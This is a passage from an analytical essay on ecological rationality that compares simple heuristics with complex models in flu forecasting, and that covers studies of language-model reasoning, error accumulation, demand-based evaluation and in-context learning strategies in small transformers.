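The rule has no adjustable parts, so it cannot overfit. The comparison covered every week for which Google's predictions exist, from 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015. On average the rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. The CDC revises its figures after first publishing them, so a forecaster at the time would have had slightly worse data. With the first-published figures, where available, the average error was 0.27 points for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

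The rule was more accurate, but these results don't show that its simplicity was the reason. Google's model used searches, while the rule used last week's official count of what it was predicting. An ordinary regression on the same count, with two parameters, did about as well as the rule on the final figures and slightly better on the first-published ones (0.24 against 0.27). No complex model in the comparison was given that count.

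Another rule that uses one number and has no adjustable parts did much worse than Google. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues predicted each week's flu from the same week a year earlier, the average error was 0.73. This rule relies on one year's flu resembling the next, which it often doesn't. The recency heuristic relies on one week resembling the next, which is roughly true even in a pandemic.

Other cases also support this view. Managers at an airline and a clothing company assumed that a customer who had bought nothing for nine months was gone. This rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing company's, while a standard statistical model misclassified 27% and 25%. The two methods tied for an online CD shop. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also cite a review of 97 comparisons between simple and complex forecasting methods, in which complexity raised the error by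 27% on average.

### What an unnoticed change costs

The econometrician Jennifer Castle, commenting on the flu study, worked out one situation in which the recency heuristic beats even the theoretically optimal model. In it, the long-run mean of some quantity shifts and the forecaster doesn't notice.

Suppose each week's figure lies halfway between last week's figure and a long-run mean of 2, plus random noise with a variance of 1. A forecaster who knows this formula has an expected squared error of 1, from the noise alone. Repeating last week's figure is worse, with an expected squared error of 1.33. Now the mean rises to 6. Once the figures have settled around 6, the old formula predicts 4 on average, which is 2 too low, so

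expected squared error of the old formula = 2² + 1 = 5.

The recency heuristic's error remains 1.33 because it does not rely on the old mean. Excluding the transition weeks, it is more accurate overall if more than one week in twelve falls after a shift that the forecaster has not yet noticed.

A simple rule is slightly less accurate while the environment is stable but much more accurate after a change. Whether it is the better choice depends on how often changes come, how large they are and how quickly someone updates the complex model. Castle cites studies in which complex models adapted better than simple ones, and Katsikopoulos and colleagues accept that the relation between simplicity and adaptability is still an open question.

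### A test on language models

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, applies the idea that less can be more to the reasoning that language models write out before they answer, treating each step as another cue. When a reasoner is unsure how far to trust its prior beliefs, each cue gives it information but also commits it further to a view of how trustworthy those beliefs are, and Bogdan's theory penalizes that commitment. In the simplest version, another cue is worth using only if it carries more information about the answer than about the reliability of the prior beliefs. The reasoner should therefore stop at some point, even if cues remain.

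Bogdan proves that this policy always makes the same choice as take-the-best if the cues are, in effect, noncompensatory. Under that condition, take-the-best already matches a weighted sum, whether or not the reasoner is uncertain about its own reliability. Bogdan also assumes a penalty for commitment. A reasoner who weighed all the evidence correctly and cared only about being right would not, on average, lose accuracy by considering one more cue. The theorem therefore can't establish whether language models lose accuracy this way, and the experiment has to test it.

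Seven models each answered 45 questions five times under each of five instructions, giving 7,875 responses. Thirty-one of the questions were meant to be deeply uncertain. The pool Bogdan drew on includes, for example, the question of whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of the continent's total trade by 2030. The other 14 questions were controls with definite answers, six on arithmetic and eight on probabilities, such as those of dice rolls. Bogdan registered the hypothesis and the criteria for success before collecting the data.

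| Instruction | Accuracy on uncertain questions |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Reason in three steps or fewer | 66.5% |
| Reason in about seven steps | 64.7% |
| Reason in about fifteen steps | 64.4% |
| Reason step by step, with no set length | 62.1% |

Averaged over the four reasoning instructions, accuracy fell by 12.7 percentage points on the uncertain questions and by only 1.7 on the controls. The study's main estimate, from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between questions and between language models, is a drop of 17.3 points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5), well above the registered threshold of 6 points. Most of the raw drop appeared as soon as the models reasoned at all, and going from three steps to fifteen lowered accuracy by only about 2 more points.

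On the uncertain questions, an answer counted as accurate only if the model chose "cannot be determined". Bogdan had also planned to include open-ended questions, with three expert graders rating the answers for coherence, but held out the 46 questions that needed graders, and nobody has scored the answers. The study therefore measures how often models withhold a definite answer. A model that gave a well-argued "no" on African trade would have been marked wrong, even though the question will have an answer in 2030.

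Another question in the pool defines an invented mathematical object, a "fnobel", by an inequality and asks whether the sequence 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4 and so on is a fnobel of order 1. The sequence satisfies the inequality, but the definition leaves "order" undefined, so both "yes" and "cannot be determined" are defensible. Reasoning did not always lower the score. In a pilot study, Mistral 7B, one of the seven models, never chose "cannot be determined" on this question when answering directly or in three steps or fewer, but chose it two times out of three under the other instructions.

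The controls can't show that deep uncertainty caused the overall drop. The control questions all have definite answers, so an instruction that made models more willing to commit to an answer would lower scores on the uncertain questions without affecting scores on the controls. A better control would be a question that plainly lacks a necessary fact, such as who is the tallest of three people when the text compares only two. If reasoning also led models to name someone in that case, deep uncertainty would not be the cause.

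The effect was large in three models of the Qwen2.5 family. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed an effect in the same direction, though neither result was conclusive alone. The two weakest models showed the opposite effect, clearly in Phi-3.5 and inconclusively in Mistral 7B. Bogdan attributes this to weak models seldom recognising unanswerable questions even without reasoning, which leaves little room for reasoning to make them worse. That may be part of the explanation, but in the pilot study Mistral chose "cannot be determined" every time on another question when answering directly, and never when told to reason. Phi-3.5's accuracy on the controls also fell by more than 20 points when it reasoned. Because the analysis compares the change on uncertain questions with the change on controls, a drop on the controls can make reasoning look helpful on the uncertain questions. Size does not explain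 the difference between models either, since the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters showed one of the strongest effects and Mistral, with the same number, showed none.

One person devised the test and analysed the results, though the data and code are public. When a registered check let the effect vary from question to question, the probability that the effect was real fell to 93.5%, just under the study's threshold of 95%. Three other checks needed confidence ratings that the study had not collected. None of the seven models was specially trained to reason at length, as the leading models now are. The study gives fairly good evidence that telling these models to reason made most of them more likely to give definite answers to questions the test's author considered undecidable. It provides little evidence about unstable environments, because nothing in the environment changed.

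### Learned models that coped

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five language models three standard psychological tests and compared them with 360 people, 120 for each test. They reworded the instructions and changed the payoffs so that the models could not simply recall published results.

In one test, players draw 80 times from four decks of cards, two of which pay well on each draw but lose out in the long run through large penalties. All five models chose the better decks more often than people did, and four came close to standard near-optimal strategies. In another, players see ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet on the colour of the box that hides a coin. The models almost always picked the commoner colour, and three of them outscored people. (OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet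 about 90% of their points whatever the odds. This comes close to maximising the expected score, but at odds of six to four it loses nearly everything four times in ten.)

These results don't bear on Gigerenzer's principle, because the decks keep the same payoffs and the boxes display the odds. The card-sorting test is more relevant. Players match cards by colour, shape or number and learn only whether each match was right. After eight correct matches in a row, the rule changes without notice. Four of the five models beat people, and DeepSeek-R1 equalled them. The other four made most of their errors by keeping to an old rule, but even a perfect player makes one such error at each change, because that error is the only way to discover the change.

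Complex models can therefore adapt to a changing environment, at least when the changes are mild. In this test, it was known in advance that the rule might change, there were only three possible rules, and feedback came after every card. None of these advantages existed for predicting swine flu. The best strategy for the test is also closely related to the recency heuristic, since it is to keep the current rule after a correct match and switch after a wrong one. The complex models played almost as if they were following a very simple rule, using the recent results in their instructions.

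Hurricane forecasting is a harder case for Gigerenzer's view because it concerns a real and dangerous environment. Google DeepMind's learned model forecast storms in real time during the 2025 season, and its predictions of their paths were among the most accurate available. These storms were new, so the model passed the kind of test Gigerenzer asks for.

The equivalent of the recency heuristic would be to predict that a storm will keep its present course and speed. Forecasters use a baseline roughly like this, but only to check whether a forecast has any skill.

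### Whether anyone can define "stable" in advance

People could reasonably call the atmosphere either stable or unstable. A defender of the principle could call it stable because the physics that moves storms does not change. Someone applying the principle ten years ago could have grouped hurricanes with flu as unstable, because no two storms are alike and the atmosphere is chaotic. If people call an environment stable only after a complex model has succeeded in it, no complex model's success can count against the principle.

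Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe an unstable environment as one where the future might differ from the past in unpredictable ways, which is true of almost any environment. They say that the main research task is to find out which situations favour which models, and that a theory should explain the answer.

The flu results suggest that it is more useful to define stability for a particular relation than for a whole situation. The relation between one week's flu and the next week's was quite stable, but the relation between one year's and the next year's was not. The relation between searches and illness drifted, partly because news reports led healthy people to search. For hurricanes, the relation that matters is between the atmosphere today and the atmosphere a few days later. Forecasters can estimate how stable such a relation is before they depend on it by fitting a model to early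 data, leaving it unchanged, and checking whether its errors grow over the following years, as they did for the first two versions of Google Flu Trends.

Economic forecasts offer some evidence that stability can be judged in advance. In a study that Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite, economists beat simple rules at predicting government spending, which moves little, and lost to them on interest rates, which move a lot. The two did about equally well on economic growth, which lies in between. Before making a forecast, anyone can look up how much a quantity has moved in the past.

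Past data cannot contain a shock that has not happened yet. A check of the years from 2003 to 2008 would have found that flu peaked regularly in winter, just before the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Judging whether a pattern might break therefore also takes some knowledge of what produces it, such as the fact that new flu viruses can spread outside winter. Similarly, an agent that moves on whenever a tool prints "done" relies on a link between that word and the state of a file, and a developer can know before anything fails that the next software update might break that link.

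## The view that mismatch describes failures only after they occur

"Mismatch" has the same weakness as "stable". If people say that a rule didn't fit its environment only after the rule has failed, they can explain any failure this way but can't predict one. A sceptic could accept all of McCoy's and Gigerenzer's results and still think that the ecological vocabulary mostly relabels known errors. Most of the arguments for this view are older than today's language models.

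### Stories about origins

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised what they called the adaptationist programme. They complained that biologists divided an animal into traits and made up a story about what natural selection had shaped each trait to do. When evidence ruled out one story, biologists replaced it with another of the same kind and seldom considered that the trait might have no purpose. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that are always left over where a dome rests on rounded arches. The artists at St Mark's in Venice decorated these spaces because they were there, but the mosaics fit so neatly that a visitor might think the architect had wanted the spaces for them.

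Stories about training are just as easy to invent. If a model miscounts the letters in a word, someone might explain that people rarely write about letter counts, so the model had little to learn from. If the model had instead counted letters well and miscounted words, the same person could have pointed to the spelling lessons and word games on the internet. Miscounting letters might also be a kind of spandrel, since a model that reads text in chunks larger than a letter might miscount letters whatever text it had trained on.

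An explanation based on origins can still be testable. The prediction about the nutcracker's memory could have been wrong, and so could those that McCoy and colleagues based on their counts of web pages. Researchers who study language models can also train a second model on different text, whereas evolutionary biologists cannot rerun history. Gould and Lewontin's charge therefore applies to explanations that someone proposes after seeing the failure, not to the whole approach. But such explanations are much easier to produce than a count of training documents.

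### Several environments to choose from

It is easier to invent mismatch explanations for a language model's failures than for a bird's, because the model has trained in several environments. Someone could explain answers that are too long by saying that raters liked thorough ones, and answers that are too short by saying that the model picked up the habits of forum posters.

A rough calculation shows how much this freedom matters. Suppose someone looks for an explanation in five parts of the training, and each part has a 30% chance of seeming to match a failure that it did not cause. If these chances are independent, then

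chance that at least one part seems to match = 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

Training would appear to explain about five out of six failures even if it had caused none of them. The 30% is invented, but whatever the starting figure, the chance of a false match rises with every extra part. McCoy and colleagues used some of this freedom when they suggested, after seeing the scores, why GPT-4 did worse with a shift of 13 than with 1 or 3.

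Having several possible environments can also allow a better test, because they often lead to different predictions. If raters' preferences made a model's answers long, the same model should have given shorter answers before it was trained on those preferences, and a developer who kept a copy from that time can check. Outsiders usually cannot, so this objection is still a strong one against explanations from outside the company.

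### Many rules from the same data

Even a complete record of a model's training might not show which rule it learned, because several rules may fit the same data, as with the stars and moons.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed that this happens in practical systems. They trained groups of models on the same data by the same procedure and varied only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as a network's starting values. The models in a group scored almost identically on held-out data, but their scores differed on new kinds of data, such as eye scans from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

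*BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020) had reported a more extreme case in language. R. Thomas McCoy, who later led the work on *Embers of Autoregression*, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary held-out examples. Their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words although neither sentence implies the other. All 100 copies had the same pretraining and were then trained on the same examples, so a forecast based only on the training environment would have had to be the same for every copy.

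Such a forecast could still have been partly right. Even the best copy did only modestly better on these pairs than the 50% expected from guessing. In the training examples, sentences that shared most of their words usually followed from one another, so anyone who knew this could have predicted that the copies would have trouble with swapped sentences, but not how much.

One trained model may also hold several rules for the same task. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to add pairs of long numbers and found its accuracy varied erratically with their length. They suspect it used different methods for different lengths. When they told it to always add digit by digit, its accuracy followed a smooth curve.

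### Distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers already have a term for a difference between training and use, which is distribution shift. A distribution states how often each combination of situation and correct outcome occurs, and it has two factors:

P(situation, outcome) = P(situation) × P(outcome | situation).

An environment in the ecological sense consists of the frequencies of situations and the relations between cues and outcomes. A sceptic can reasonably ask why these need a second name.

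One answer is that a shift concerns only the data, and whether it does any harm depends on the rule. In the example with three yes-or-no cues, the change to equal weights made take-the-best slightly less accurate but made tallying more accurate. Under the old weights, tallying gets 21 of the 28 pairs right, gets one wrong and has to guess on six, for an expected accuracy of about 86%. Under equal weights it makes no mistakes. A rule can also stop serving its purpose without any shift, if people start using it for a different goal.

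But the sceptic is right that a statistician can express all of this without the ecological vocabulary, by choosing a rule, a distribution and a measure of loss and then calculating the rule's average loss. The research programme does add particular results, such as the proof that take-the-best agrees with a weighted sum when the weights are noncompensatory. Researchers can use those results to make predictions only if they can state the rule and measure the structure of the environment, which they can rarely do for a language model.

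The term "ecological rationality" is also ambiguous, because economists use it in two ways. *Two types of ecological rationality* (Dekker and Remic, 2018) contrasts Gigerenzer's sense with that of the economist Vernon Smith. Gigerenzer judges the strategy a person uses, while Smith judges a whole system of people, institutions and norms, such as a market whose prices settle where theory predicts even though no single trader chose rationally. In Smith's sense, a group could be ecologically rational even if each member followed a poor rule. People who apply the term to several AI agents working together would have to say which sense they mean.

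### Choosing from the toolbox

Gigerenzer describes the mind as an adaptive toolbox with different heuristics for different jobs. Critics within psychology object that the toolbox account predicts little unless someone also explains how the mind picks a tool. According to Dekker and Remic, Gigerenzer is not interested in fully describing how the mind works and attributes biases to the flawed use of heuristics. A person's success or failure then becomes the evidence for whether they chose a fitting tool.

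Suppose that, in the three-cue example, a person's toolbox holds take-the-best and tallying. The two rules pick the same option in 21 of the 28 pairs. In the other seven, tallying either picks the opposite option or has to guess, so the theory allows both answers and neither could count against it. Each extra tool is likely to add more such pairs.

Psychologists have tried to supply the missing part. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL: A Theory of How People Learn to Select Strategies*, proposed that people learn from payoffs which strategy to use. Each strategy has an expectancy, which grows by whatever the person earns when using it, and

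chance of using a strategy = its expectancy / the sum of all expectancies.

If take-the-best and a weighted sum both start with expectancies of 10, and take-the-best then earns 20 while the weighted sum earns 10, their expectancies become 30 and 20, so the person uses take-the-best 60% of the time. Rieskamp and Otto tested this by having people judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. With feedback, people gradually moved towards the strategy that earned more in their environment, as the theory predicts.

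Other psychologists doubt that there are separate tools. Ben Newell, in *Re-visions of Rationality?* (2005), discussed the alternative of an adjustable spanner, a single process that gathers evidence until one option is far enough ahead. If a small lead is enough, the process stops at the first useful cue, as take-the-best does. If it needs a large lead, it uses nearly all the cues, as a weighted sum does. Researchers often cannot tell from choices alone whether people have switched tools or changed the lead they require.

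This problem is harder for language models. A model's learned parameters stay fixed during use, so whatever selects a rule has to respond to the input text. The selection is therefore also a learned rule with its own cues, and it can mismatch its environment even when all the rules it chooses from are sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro may be an example, if the length of the numbers prompted it to change methods. Nobody has a theory like Rieskamp and Otto's that would have predicted the lengths at which it would do so.

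### Forecasting errors from the length of a task

Researchers can forecast some errors without asking how a model came to make them. Raju and Netrapalli studied long, repetitive tasks with one correct answer, in which each step depends on only a few tokens. When adding two numbers by hand, for example, each step uses only one digit from each number and a carry.

Their explanation starts from attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. If the weights are slightly off, irrelevant tokens have a small influence, and in a long problem these influences add up. Raju and Netrapalli picture the accumulated error as an arrow that can point in q independent directions. Each component of the arrow is random, with a mean of zero and a typical size that grows in proportion to the length of the problem, c. When the arrow becomes longer than some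 threshold, the model produces a wrong token. The chance that this never happens is

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, γ is its incomplete version and r is a rate of noise per token. The formula is simpler when there are two directions. The squared length of the arrow then follows an exponential distribution, and the accuracy is

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The table compares this, for r = 0.0001, with a model in which every step has the same independent chance of error. A chance of about 0.46% per step makes the two agree at a length of 100.

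| Length of the problem | Accumulating error | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 91% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

As error accumulates, accuracy stays almost perfect for a while and then collapses. The formula produces this collapse without any change of rule or any reference to the training data, though an observer might attribute it to mismatch and say that the model had trained on short problems and could not handle longer ones.

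Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks. The tasks included reversing lists, multiplying by 7,869, adding binary numbers and solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. They put a complete procedure for the puzzle in the prompt so that the models did not have to work one out. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, which counts against the earlier suggestion that such collapses are failures of reasoning. Of the 24 combinations of task and model, the formula failed completely only for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, although it was noticeably off in a few others.

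Raju and Netrapalli fitted r and q separately for each task and model, so the close agreement mainly shows that the curve has the right shape. It does not yet show that the curve can predict accuracy in advance. A stricter test would estimate both numbers from short problems and use them to predict accuracy on long ones.

Their interpretation of the numbers is also less well supported than the curve. They read q as roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens. But on one task, repeated multiplication and addition with small numbers, q was about 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 for DeepSeek R1 and 14 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the possible answers were the same for all three models. A version in which the error grows with the square root of the length fits the data equally well on average. They preferred the other version because its values of q are easier to interpret.

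The account of attention led to the practical prediction that, if models confuse similar tokens, labelling each digit with its place should help. Raju and Netrapalli prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials, so that each digit had its own power of x, and then multiply the polynomials. With this prompt, Flash did better at multiplication than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

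The formula does not explain why r differs between tasks. All three models were worse at adding binary numbers than decimal ones. Someone who favours explanations from training could say that binary sums are rarer in text, while someone who favours noisy attention could say that a string of ones and zeros contains more tokens that look alike. Both explanations are plausible, but they are made after the result is known.

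### Matching demands to abilities

The second method covers ordinary questions as well as long calculations. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate each question's demands and each model's abilities on the same 18 scales, which include logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and recognising which information is relevant. A written guide defines the levels of each scale, from 0 to 5 and above, with examples. GPT-4o applied the guide to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

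They then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. For example, Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability there is only 2.

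To make the forecasts, the group trained a small statistical model for each language model. It takes the 18 demands and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and it estimates the probability of success. The usual score for such forecasts is AUROC, the chance that the forecast gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen question the language model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

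In the journal version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) compared the profile with a single number, GPT-4o's 1-to-5 rating of each question's difficulty. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. "New" means that the forecasting method was not trained on any questions from that task or benchmark.

| Basis of the forecast | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
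|---|---|---|---|
| Full demand profile | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Profile without atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| A language model trained to predict success from the question | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average of numerical codes for the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One rating of difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The forecast from word codes did well on familiar tasks but slightly worse than chance on new benchmarks. It had presumably learned which words went with easy questions in particular benchmarks, which Geirhos and colleagues would call a shortcut. The forecast from the full profile did better on new benchmarks, where its probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained language model.

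These forecasts are useful but weaker than some summaries suggest. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a general-audience article about the research, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This figure probably comes from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is for familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o and only 0.71 for OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models.

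One of the 18 scales, atypicality, comes close to the idea of a training environment. It measures how unlikely it is that a question, or one like it, has appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests. If familiarity mattered as much as the ecological view implies, removing this scale should make the forecasts less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues removed it together with volume (the time a competent person would need) and guessability, AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02.

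That result only weakly supports the sceptic's view. GPT-4o judged atypicality by reading the question, and nobody checked its judgement against the text the 15 models trained on. Atypical questions also tend to be demanding in other ways, so the remaining scales could make up for much of what was removed.

Profiles also offer a rival explanation for many apparent mismatches. Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another because the second test is harder. A researcher who saw only the two scores might wrongly conclude that the model's heuristics had stopped working in an unfamiliar environment.

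### What would make a mismatch account predictive

Each of the sceptic's objections can be answered, but only by doing more than naming an environment and pointing to a failure. An account of a mismatch counts as predictive if it meets four conditions.

1. Researchers measure the training environment without using the failure as evidence. They might count documents, record how often each rewarded task occurred, or calculate a cue's validity in the training data. A remark that a situation "must have been rare" does not count.
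2. They state the rule precisely enough for two people to derive the same answers from it. If the model might have several rules, they also state when it uses each one.
3. They state the direction and the size of the failure before the test. "Accuracy will fall by 20 to 30 points when the tool prints 'done' after a failed write" could turn out to be wrong in either direction, while "the agent may struggle with new tools" could hardly turn out to be wrong at all.
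4. Their forecast is better than one based only on the difficulty of the task and the general ability of the model.

The counts of cipher names in *Embers of Autoregression* nearly meet the first condition, but the theory built on them predicts only the direction of an effect.

The hardest part for an account of mismatch is probably to beat a forecast based on difficulty and ability. On new benchmarks, one difficulty rating per question already reaches an AUROC of 0.70, and a demand profile reaches 0.75. Adding measurements of mismatch to the forecast would have to produce a higher AUROC than either.

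Zhou and colleagues point out that two very similar wordings of a question would usually get the same demand levels even if a model answered them differently. Shortcuts produce this kind of difference. Decoding a cipher with a shift of 12 should demand about as much reasoning as one with a shift of 13, so a profile without atypicality would predict nearly the same accuracy for both. For GPT-4, that prediction would have been badly wrong. A profile of abilities also leaves out what a model tends to do when it could do better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need (2026)* builds on the same ratings to measure these tendencies, which it calls propensities.

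However, an average over thousands of ordinary questions could hide a success. If shortcuts decide only 2% of a model's answers, an account that predicted all of them would barely change the overall AUROC. Researchers would therefore also need to compare the forecasts on pairs of tasks that are equally demanding but differ in how common they were in training.

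## Experiments that change the training data and watch the strategy change

Only OpenAI could retrain GPT-4 on text in which every cipher was equally common, so McCoy and colleagues had to infer the effect of its training text from rough counts of web pages. Researchers who train a small network from scratch can change one property of the data, keep the network and the training procedure the same, and see whether the network learns a different strategy. If the strategy changes by more than it varies between repeated runs on the same kind of data, the change in the data must have caused it.

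Designed data also let researchers specify the candidate strategies. Someone who wrote the program that produces the data can work out the best possible strategy for it and calculate what that strategy would predict for any input, which nobody can do for text from the internet. But the tasks are far simpler than anything people use a language model for.

### Two ways to predict the next ball

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applied rational analysis, the method McCoy and colleagues took from Anderson, to small versions of the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. The paper studied in-context learning, in which a network adapts its predictions to the examples in its input while its learned parameters stay fixed.

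The simplest task uses urns that contain balls of several types. Before training, the experimenters create D urns and choose the proportions in each at random, with every possible mix equally likely. To make a training sequence, they pick one urn at random and draw, say, 128 balls from it, putting each ball back. The network sees the balls in order and predicts each next one without knowing which urn they come from. The number of urns, D, is the task diversity, which ranges from 4 to 4,096.

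Two strategies are ideal for different purposes. The memorising predictor assumes that the balls come from one of the D training urns. It works out how probable each urn is, given the balls so far, and averages the urns' proportions accordingly. The generalising predictor assumes that the urn could have any mix at all. If there are m types of ball, and n of the t balls so far were of a given type, then

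generalising prediction for that type = (n + 1) / (t + m).

Both predictors apply Bayes' rule, but the first uses a prior over only the tasks seen in training, while the second uses a prior over the whole distribution those tasks came from. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, analyse the same urns and find the word "memorising" misleading for the first predictor, because it stores the urns rather than the training sequences and so also predicts well on new sequences from those urns.

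Suppose there are two colours and two training urns, A with 80% red balls and B with 20%. A sequence of three red balls and one blue has probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 under urn A and 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064 under urn B, so A is 16 times as likely. The memorising predictor gives red a probability of (16 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 17, or about 76%, for the next ball. The generalising predictor gives it (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or about 67%.

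| Balls so far | Source | True chance of red | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 red, 1 blue | urn A | 80% | 76% | 67% |
| 8 red, 2 blue | urn A | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 11 red, 9 blue | new urn | 50% | 76% | 55% |
| 60 red, 40 blue | new urn | 60% | 80% | 60% |

On urn A, the memorising predictor becomes accurate sooner because it only has to distinguish between two urns. On the new urns it is badly wrong, and more evidence doesn't help. Drawing a hundred balls from an urn that is 60% red only raises the probability it assigns to urn A.

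This mismatch doesn't involve a heuristic, because both predictors use every ball they have seen and ignore no information. The memorising predictor is the best possible strategy for its training environment, but its assumptions make it fail elsewhere.

Memorising can also badly hurt a trained network's predictions on new data. Cagnetta and Christensen trained a small transformer on 32 urns with 64 types of ball. It matched the memorising predictor on those urns, but on new urns it did worse than a rule that gives all 64 types the same probability. When trained on 8,192 urns, the network followed the generalising predictor on both old and new urns.

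### Why the preference changes during training

Wurgaft and colleagues scored each network from 0, if its predictions matched the generalising predictor, to 1, if they matched the memorising one. After a fixed amount of training, networks that had seen few urns scored near 1 and those that had seen many scored near 0. With an intermediate number of urns, a network started out close to the generalising predictor and later moved to the memorising one, losing its earlier ability to handle new urns. They found the same pattern in networks trained to fit linear relationships and in networks trained to classify items.

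It isn't obvious why a network should learn the generalising strategy at all, when memorising gives better predictions on the training data. Their explanation treats training as a comparison of two hypotheses by Bayes' rule:

odds of memorising over generalising = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The likelihood ratio depends on loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what actually came next, averaged over the data. If the two predictors have losses of L_G and L_M, then n sequences change the logarithm of the odds by n × (L_G − L_M), which is positive because memorising has the lower loss on the training urns. But a network extracts less from each sequence than an ideal learner would. Its loss usually falls along a power law, with the part above the final level shrinking as 1/N^α after N training steps. Summing that part over all the steps gives a total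 roughly proportional to N^(1−α), so the paper replaces n with γN^(1−α), where γ is a constant.

The prior odds represent the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions first. In theory, the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that carries it out, which nobody can compute. They therefore compressed each predictor's code, together with any data it needs, using four standard compression programs and took the smallest result. The memorising predictor needs a table of all the urns, so its size, S_M, grows with task diversity. The generalising predictor needs only a short formula, so its size, S_G, does not. The disadvantage of memorising is then

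C = ln 2 × (S_M^β − S_G^β),

where β sets how strongly the network avoids complexity. Putting the two parts together gives the logarithm of the odds,

η = γN^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − C,

and the network's prediction should be an average of the two predictors in which memorising has a share of 1 / (1 + e^(−η)).

Some invented numbers show how this works. Let γ be 1, α be 0.5, the difference in loss be 0.02 and C be 4.

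| Training steps | Advantage from lower loss | η | Share of memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | −2 | 12% |
| 40,000 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 90,000 | 6 | 2 | 88% |

Early in training the network has little evidence, so the simpler strategy dominates. The evidence for memorising keeps growing, while the penalty for complexity stays the same.

Adding urns delays the change in two ways. The table of urns gets longer, which raises C. The training urns also cover more of the possible mixes, so assuming that any mix could occur adds less to the loss, and the difference in loss between the two strategies shrinks. If C doubled to 8 and this difference halved to 0.01, the strategies would tie at 640,000 steps instead of 40,000.

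### Predicting a network's outputs without looking inside it

The formula has three unknown numbers, α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated them from the networks' outputs in 80% of the combinations of task diversity and training time, then tested the formula on the other 20%. They repeated this for 72 sets of conditions, varying sequence length, task complexity and network width. The predictions were almost perfect in both the fitted and the held-out combinations. Across all the sets, the average rank correlation with the networks' outputs was 0.97 for the urns. The formula explained 97% of the variance in the linear task, and its agreement with the outputs in classification was 0.92. An earlier method, which estimated the mixture separately for every combination, would often have needed more than 900 fitted numbers per set.

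Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve. With thousands of urns, the two predictors make nearly the same predictions for the training urns, so almost any mixture of them would fit. The formula also gets the mixture right, which is a more demanding test. The share it assigns to memorising had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with the networks' measured positions between the two predictors.

These figures come from fairly narrow tests, though. The held-out combinations came from the same grid as the fitted ones, and the formula predicted outputs only for sequences from training urns. Wurgaft and colleagues call extending it to new urns an important next step. The formula also fails at the start of training, when it implies that an untrained network already generalises, so they apply it only after an initial period.

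Still, this comes much closer than *Embers of Autoregression* to predicting failures from mismatch. The experimenters know the training environment exactly, and they fully state both rules and the conditions for using each. Their formula gives the size of an effect as well as its direction. However, they did not compare the formula's predictions with a forecast based on task difficulty.

### When generalisation gives way

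Setting η to zero gives the number of training steps at which a network should change over:

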